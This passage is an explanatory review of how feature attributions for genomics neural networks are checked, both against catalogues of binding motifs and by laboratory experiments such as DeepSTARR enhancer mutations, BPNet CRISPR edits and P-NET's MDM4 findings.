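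GATA1's second place is also fairly uncertain. When Han and Kim trained more networks, its corrected score ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 over five runs, while the score for MAX ranged from 0.28 to 0.33 over three. GATA1 scored 0.48 to 0.49 in the first three runs and much lower in the other two, although the networks predicted equally well. Even three training runs can therefore make a score look more stable than it is. The gap between these proteins and the other two is much more reliable, because the scores for SP1 and TBP stayed within 0.03 of zero in every run.

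The paper gives two conflicting accounts of where its main scores come from. One table's caption says they were measured on Han and Kim's own networks, but another passage says they were read off a figure in the audit. The repeated training runs gave similar values, which makes the first account more likely.

### When the model does not need the motif

More importantly, Han and Kim suggest that the explanations for SP1 and TBP didn't highlight the binding sites because the networks didn't use them. To test this, they gave the networks random sequences, which would contain a proper binding site only by chance. They also gave them blank sequences, in which every letter is N, for "unknown". The table shows the average output, where 1 means that the network predicts binding with certainty.

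| Protein | Real binding sequences | Random sequences | Blank sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.797 | 0.303 | 0.596 |
| GATA1 | 0.950 | 0.718 | 0.060 |
| MAX | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.032 |
| TBP | 0.745 | 0.983 | 0.187 |
| SP1 | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.200 |

For TBP and SP1, random sequences scored higher than real ones, so the networks had evidently learned to recognise something that random DNA also has. Han and Kim had matched the share of G and C between the positive and negative sequences, so it was not simply that share. The networks may have recognised short combinations of letters, such as CG, which is rare in most human DNA but common in random sequences and near the start of many genes. Consistent with this, simple models that only count short strings of letters were nearly as accurate as the full networks for SP1 and TBP, but much less accurate for CTCF. If a network recognises TBP's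 sequences by such counts, a faithful explanation will spread its attributions over the whole sequence, and their overlap with the TATA box will be no better than chance.

The data also lacked the intended contrast between the two proteins. Zhou and colleagues had chosen SP1 because it binds DNA rich in G and C, and TBP because it binds DNA rich in A and T. But G and C made up 58% of the sequences for both, because the TATA box is only a few letters in a much longer stretch.

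The audit's models may also have ignored the TATA box because few of the TBP sequences contained a listed site. Counting both bound and unbound sequences, the share was 5% for TBP, compared with 11% for SP1 and 41% for CTCF. If half of the sequences were positive, only about one in ten of TBP's positive sequences had a listed site, and a model had to recognise the rest in some other way. Such a low share would not be surprising biologically, since most places where cells start reading a gene lack a standard TATA box (He and Danko, 2024, *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling*).

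He and Danko also provide evidence that explanations can find these motifs when a network's task depends on them. They trained a network to predict exactly where cells start copying DNA into RNA, and how much they copy, and explained it with DeepSHAP. When they clustered the highlighted stretches from many sequences, they found the TATA box and the motif of the protein family that includes SP1. The TATA box mattered mainly for the exact starting point, and the SP1-type motif mainly for the amount. This study used a different network and explanation method, and finding a motif in thousands of combined maps is easier than locating it in each sequence. Still, the result suggests that nothing about the motifs themselves prevents Shapley-type methods from finding them.

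For SP1 and TBP, Han and Kim's explanation is therefore more convincing than a general failure of the methods, although the random sequences alone do not prove it. The MAX network also gave random sequences almost the same score as real ones, yet the explanations recovered its binding sites well above chance. A network can use both a motif and the general composition of the DNA. A more direct test would be to replace the letters of the listed site, separately replace another stretch of the same length, and compare the effects on the output. If replacing the site made no more difference than replacing the other stretch, the network would not be using the site.

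### A blank sequence that still looks like a binding site

In the last column of the table, the network gives CTCF a score of 0.596 even with no DNA letters, so it would classify a blank sequence as one that CTCF binds. This undermines a deletion test, which assumes that the prediction falls as the evidence is removed. Deleting every letter must bring the output to 0.596, however good the explanation is.

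Han and Kim replaced letters with N in 200 CTCF sequences, starting with those that had the highest attributions. The average output fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 replacements, then rose to 0.767 after 128, a quarter of the sequence. The Ns apparently acted as evidence for binding. Replacing 32 letters in random order lowered the output more, to 0.401. Taken at face value, this would mean that the explanations for CTCF are worse than random, although they had recovered its binding sites better than those of any other protein.

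For SP1 and TBP, the two tests disagreed in the opposite direction. Deleting the letters with the highest attributions lowered the output by about one standard deviation more than deleting random letters did. Blank sequences scored only about 0.2 for these two proteins, so deletions could lower the output. This supports Han and Kim's view that the explanations identified letters the networks depended on, mostly outside the binding sites. With Nucleotide Transformer, however, Zhou and colleagues found that predictions for SP1 and TBP barely fell whichever method they used to choose the letters, so the conclusion may not apply to every model.

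A different filler wouldn't solve the problem for all five proteins. Random letters would work better than Ns for CTCF, because random sequences scored only 0.303. But they would be useless for TBP, whose network scored them at 0.983. Han and Kim recommend running the network on a fully masked input, which takes almost no time, before any deletion test.

Deletion also changes how DNABERT-2 divides its input. The model reads DNA in chunks of several letters, and an N breaks up the chunk it falls in. A sequence of 512 letters normally makes about 112 chunks, but after 50 deletions it makes about 186. Part of any change in the output may therefore come from the new chunks rather than the missing letters. HyenaDNA reads single letters and doesn't have this problem, so deletion results from the two models can't be compared fairly.

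Medical images have the same difficulty. Sridhar, Xue and Wong describe a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026). When they blacked out other parts of the scan, leaving the tumour visible, the network changed its answer to "healthy". Across many scans, blacked-out patches systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy", whereas Ns pushed the CTCF network towards "bound".

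This affects Shapley values as well as the tests of them, because methods such as KernelSHAP also run the network on inputs with missing parts. If a researcher used the blank sequence as the background for CTCF, then by completeness the attributions for an average binding sequence would add up to only 0.201 (0.797 minus 0.596), even if the binding site were the network's only real evidence.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a simple correction that leaves the network unchanged and trains a linear adjustment of its outputs, so that predictions for masked images agree better with those for complete images. With this adjustment, SHAP and LIME were better at finding features in the brain scans that were enough to preserve the original prediction. But this test used masked images too, on which the adjusted network is bound to do better. Also, the attributions describe the adjusted network, which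 may not be the one a hospital uses.

### Reading a match or a mismatch

A mismatch with known biology can come from an error in the explanation, the model or the catalogue. Nagai and colleagues similarly point out that in gene regulation, a misleading interpretation may come from a model that generalises poorly rather than from the explanation method. They recommend following up attributions with edits to the sequence. Removing a motif shows whether the model's prediction depends on it, and inserting it into many random sequences shows whether it is enough by itself. For the TBP network, the insertion test would have exposed the problem immediately, because the random sequences scored 0.983 before any motif was inserted.

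Zhou and colleagues recommend stopping if several methods disagree strongly or do no better than random, since the explanations are then probably unreliable. This is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the biology, but a researcher who stopped there with SP1 might not discover that the network had learned the composition of the DNA, which is also worth knowing.

A match with known biology can also be misleading if the model has learned nothing about the disease. Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, trained a network to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from gene activity in the blood of 76 people. Its average AUROC was 0.62. When Ali shuffled the diagnoses and retrained the network 150 times, about a third of the results were at least as good as the comparable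 result with the real diagnoses. Genes that ranked high by the network's attention weights tended to rank low by SHAP, and no gene's activity differed reliably between people with and without the disorder.

The data still contained well-known groups of genes that rise and fall together in blood, such as genes for the immune response. If such genes ranked near the top, the match with the literature would look convincing even if the network's predictions were no better than chance.

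## Laboratory experiments on what the explanations suggest

Laboratory experiments can test new findings that can't be checked against a catalogue of what biologists have already recorded. A researcher uses the attributions to form a hypothesis, for example that a certain motif raises a gene's activity, then changes the DNA, the gene or the cell accordingly and measures the result. Zhou and colleagues found such experiments in very few genomics papers.

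The teams that built the networks DeepSTARR, BPNet and P-NET ran laboratory experiments on what their explanations suggested. The DeepSTARR team used DeepSHAP, and the other two used DeepLIFT, the method on which DeepSHAP is built. None of them computed exact Shapley values.

### Mutating thousands of fly enhancers

Enhancers are stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. *DeepSTARR predicts enhancer activity from DNA sequence* (de Almeida, Reiter and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to predict an enhancer's activity in fruit fly cells from its 249-letter sequence. The network makes separate predictions for developmental genes and for housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells need. On DNA not used in training, the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.68 for developmental genes and 0.74 for housekeeping genes. Two repeats of the experiment agreed only slightly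 better with each other, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.76.

De Almeida and colleagues computed DeepSHAP attributions with 100 shuffled versions of each sequence as the background, and used MoDISco to combine the highlighted stretches into motifs. They then had 21,758 DNA sequences synthesized, including intact, mutated and artificial enhancers, and measured their activity in fly cells. Only some of these experiments tested the attributions, while others tested predictions that the researchers got by running the network on altered or artificial sequences.

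| Experiment | Where the prediction came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutate five enhancers stretch by stretch | Attributions | Average correlation of 0.73 |
| Destroy 12 types of motif | Motifs built from attributions | Activity fell in the expected type of enhancer |
| Swap the letters next to strong and weak GATA motifs | Attributions | Activity changed in the expected direction |
| Destroy 1,013 single GATA motifs | Network run on the mutated sequences | Correlation of 0.53 |
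| Compare GATA motifs near to and far from another GATA motif | Network run on random DNA with added motifs | Distant motifs mattered more, as predicted |
| Test 249 artificial enhancers | Network run on a billion random sequences | Correlation of 0.62 |

The first experiment tests the attributions most directly, because it covered stretches with low attributions as well as high ones. A correlation of 0.73 means the attributions account for about half of the variation in the measured effects. That is a good result, but it comes from only five enhancers.

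The second experiment was much larger, with 4,960 motif mutations in almost 1,900 enhancers. Destroying any of the eight developmental motifs substantially reduced the activity of developmental enhancers but not of housekeeping ones, and the four housekeeping motifs showed the opposite pattern. Destroying three random patterns of similar length had no effect, so damage to the sequence alone does not explain the losses.

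Biologists already knew that many of these motifs occur in fly enhancers. However, three of the developmental motifs (SREBP, CREB and ETS) are hardly more common in these enhancers than elsewhere, so a search for unusually frequent patterns would have missed them. Their success is therefore better evidence for the explanations than that of a familiar motif like GATA.

The experiment with neighbouring letters tested whether the letters beside a GATA motif influence its effect on enhancer activity. Copies with the same core, GATAA, had very different attributions, depending partly on the letters next to it. De Almeida and colleagues took 47 enhancers that each contained a strong and a weak copy, and exchanged the two letters on either side. Giving the strong copy the weak copy's neighbours reduced activity, and the reverse exchange increased it. They had designed such exchanges for 100 enhancers,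 but included only the 47 in which destroying the strong copy had at least twice the effect of destroying the weak one.

The correlation of 0.53 for single GATA motifs shows that the network was often wrong about individual sites. Measurement error probably explains only part of this, since repeated measurements of the sequences had correlations of at least 0.94. The researchers tested 1,013 sites and reported the overall agreement, so readers can see the failures as well as the successes.

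### Editing the genome of mouse stem cells

DeepSTARR's developers tested enhancers outside their normal place in the genome, whereas Avsec, Weilert and colleagues edited the genome itself (*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, 2021). Their network, BPNet, predicts where four proteins bind along 1,000 letters of DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. They computed DeepLIFT scores for each protein's binding and, like DeepSTARR's developers, found motifs with MoDISco.

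The DeepLIFT scores suggested that proteins often bind with the help of other proteins' motifs. To find out how this depends on distance, Avsec and colleagues inserted pairs of motifs into random DNA, removed motifs from real sequences, and ran the network on the altered sequences. It predicted that a Sox2 motif helps the protein Nanog bind nearby, but that a Nanog motif does not help Sox2. Nagai and colleagues point out that attributions do not show how motifs interact, so attributions alone could not have established this rule.

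Avsec and colleagues then chose a region of the genome with both motifs and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters in one or the other. They grew three separate cell lines for each edit and measured the binding of both proteins.

| Edit | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 motif changed | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
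| Nanog motif changed | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

All four results matched the network's predictions. Biologists already knew that Sox2 and Nanog can attach to each other, but this did not show which one helps the other to bind. Earlier studies had also disagreed about what Nanog's motif looks like, so the loss of binding after the second edit is useful support for the motif that Avsec and colleagues found with DeepLIFT.

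The experiment covered only one region, which the researchers chose because it suited the test. The result was repeatable there across three cell lines, but this does not show that the rule applies to the other 147,973 regions in the data. The experiment also did not compare letters with high and low attributions, since both edits altered motifs.

Avsec and colleagues also tested the attributions more broadly, using an earlier study in which other researchers removed either Oct4 or Sox2 from stem cells and recorded where the DNA became less or more accessible. Avsec and colleagues ranked copies of the relevant motifs by their DeepLIFT scores and checked how many lay in the affected regions. This ranking did better than rankings by how closely each copy resembled the standard motif. The test is less precise than an edit, because removing a protein affects the whole cell, but it covers many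 sites, so the result does not depend on one favourable example.

### A gene linked to drug resistance in prostate cancer

The P-NET experiments are less directly related to what the network predicts. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained P-NET to distinguish 680 primary prostate tumours from 333 advanced prostate cancers that had become resistant to hormone treatment, based on mutations and on extra or missing copies of genes. The network achieved an AUROC of 0.93.

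DeepLIFT gave high scores to the units for AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, genes already linked to advanced prostate cancer, and to the units for some less expected genes, including MDM4, FGFR1, NOTCH1 and PDGFA. Elmarakeby and colleagues report that laboratory tests confirmed MDM4 and FGFR1. According to a Broad Institute summary of their work, the experiments showed that MDM4 mediates resistance to enzalutamide, a drug that blocks the effect of male hormones on the tumour. The researchers therefore suggest MDM4 as a possible target for treatment.

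This experiment is stronger evidence about the biology of MDM4 than about the explanation. P-NET does not predict how a cell responds to enzalutamide, so the experiment did not test any of P-NET's outputs. Two confirmed genes are also not enough to calculate a success rate, which would require the number of high-scoring genes that failed and the results for low-scoring genes.

The hypothesis could also have come from other sources. Extra copies of MDM4 were more common in the advanced cancers, so counting copies would have drawn attention to that part of the chromosome. Tumours often copy neighbouring genes along with MDM4, which makes it hard to tell from the data which gene matters. Elmarakeby and colleagues acknowledge that MDM4 outscored neighbours such as PKP1 partly because of its role in the biological pathways they had built into the network. That information may have led them to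 the right gene, but if so, the experiment confirms existing knowledge about pathways as much as anything the network learned. This possibility should be taken seriously because Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that well-connected units in P-NET got high scores even with shuffled labels.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use similar methods on more proteins and in living animals, but they don't always test the attributions. For the 2026 edition of JASPAR, a public database of binding motifs, researchers trained a separate BPNet model on each of many human data sets and extracted motifs with DeepLIFT and MoDISco. They checked the motifs against experiments on protein binding outside living cells, which provide independent evidence because the models were trained on binding inside cells. But the researchers used these checks to decide which motifs to keep, so the resulting motifs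 for 240 proteins in *JASPAR 2026* do not show how often the method fails.

In *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* (2026), researchers used deep networks to design enhancers for particular tissues and measured the enhancers' activity in mouse embryos. Like DeepSTARR's artificial enhancers, these test the networks' predictions rather than explanations of them, because a designed enhancer can work even if an attribution map would highlight the wrong letters in it.

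In *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025), the researchers first cut whole enhancers out of immune cells' DNA, then used a relative of BPNet to score the letters in those enhancers. In one enhancer, two of the highlighted motifs appeared at every stage of the cells' development and two only at later stages. Cutting out the whole enhancer removes high- and low-scoring letters together, so it cannot show whether the highlighted ones were responsible for the enhancer's effect. The researchers accordingly say that their assignment of proteins to these motifs still needs experimental validation.

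### What a successful experiment confirms

A laboratory experiment measures what happens in a cell, but faithfulness concerns what happens in the network. To learn about both, a researcher can make the same change in the cell's DNA and in the network's input. Suppose the attributions highlight a motif and the researcher destroys it:

| Network's prediction | Activity in the cell | Most likely explanation |
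|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The network uses the motif, and so does the cell |
| Falls | Stays the same | The explanation is faithful, but the network is wrong about the cell |
| Stays the same | Falls | The motif matters in the cell, but the network may not use it |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The highlight may be an error |

In the third case, an experiment would seem to confirm an explanation that may be wrong about the network. This could happen if the explanation method tends to highlight well-known motifs whether or not the network uses them.

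A fall in activity after mutating the highlighted letters is weak evidence for the explanation unless mutating other letters has less effect. For example, suppose a researcher destroys 20 highlighted sites and activity falls in 18 cases. If it also falls in 17 of 20 cases for sites with low attributions, the explanation was hardly better than choosing at random. If it falls in only 2 of those 20, the attributions clearly identified the sites that matter. DeepSTARR's five fully mutated enhancers are so informative because they include tests of stretches with low attributions.

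Researchers need to test the low-attribution sites in an experiment that measures what the network predicts. In *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, a network that predicts protein binding learned the Nanog motif, while a network that predicts DNA accessibility did not. If a researcher edited the motif and Nanog stopped binding, this would not show that the accessibility network's explanation was wrong.

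Confirming a surprising hypothesis can also support an explanation without such a comparison. If biologists already thought a motif was 95% likely to matter, its success in the laboratory is little evidence for the attributions, because existing knowledge would have led to the same experiment. Success is more informative for a motif like the weakly enriched SREBP motif, which other methods would probably have missed. One surprising success could still be luck, particularly if the researchers tried many candidates and reported only the best.

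A failed experiment does not necessarily count against a Shapley value either. In the earlier example of a sequence with two copies of a motif, one copy is enough for the full effect. If an enhancer's activity is 10 with one or both copies and 2 with neither, each copy has a Shapley value of 4, but destroying just one leaves the activity at 10. To test these values, the researcher would have to destroy each copy separately and then both together. These mutants and the intact enhancer cover all four coalitions, so the researcher could calculate Shapley values from the measured activity and compare them with the network's. De Almeida and colleagues made some mutants with a single copy of a motif destroyed and others with all copies destroyed.

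### Why DNA suits these experiments better than patient records

DNA models suit laboratory tests because a researcher can make the same change, such as replacing an A with a C, in both the network's input and the cell. Laboratories can also test thousands of sequences at once and measure the same quantity that the network predicts. Nagai and colleagues recommend using the results of such experiments to improve the networks. Researchers then need new experiments for an independent test, because the network has already been trained on the old results.

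Results from cells in a dish may not hold in a whole animal. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* warns that networks trained on data from such cells may generalise poorly to living organisms.

Gene-activity models are harder to test. Switching off one gene usually changes the activity of others, so the altered cell differs from the original input in more than one number. Patient records are harder still, because many of their features are signs of a patient's condition rather than things a doctor can change. No experiment can change a patient's age to check its attribution. A doctor could give a drug that lowers lactate, but it might also affect blood pressure, the kidneys and the heart. If the drug reduced deaths in a randomised trial, this would show that the treatment works, but not that it works by lowering lactate or that the network's attribution for lactate was correct.
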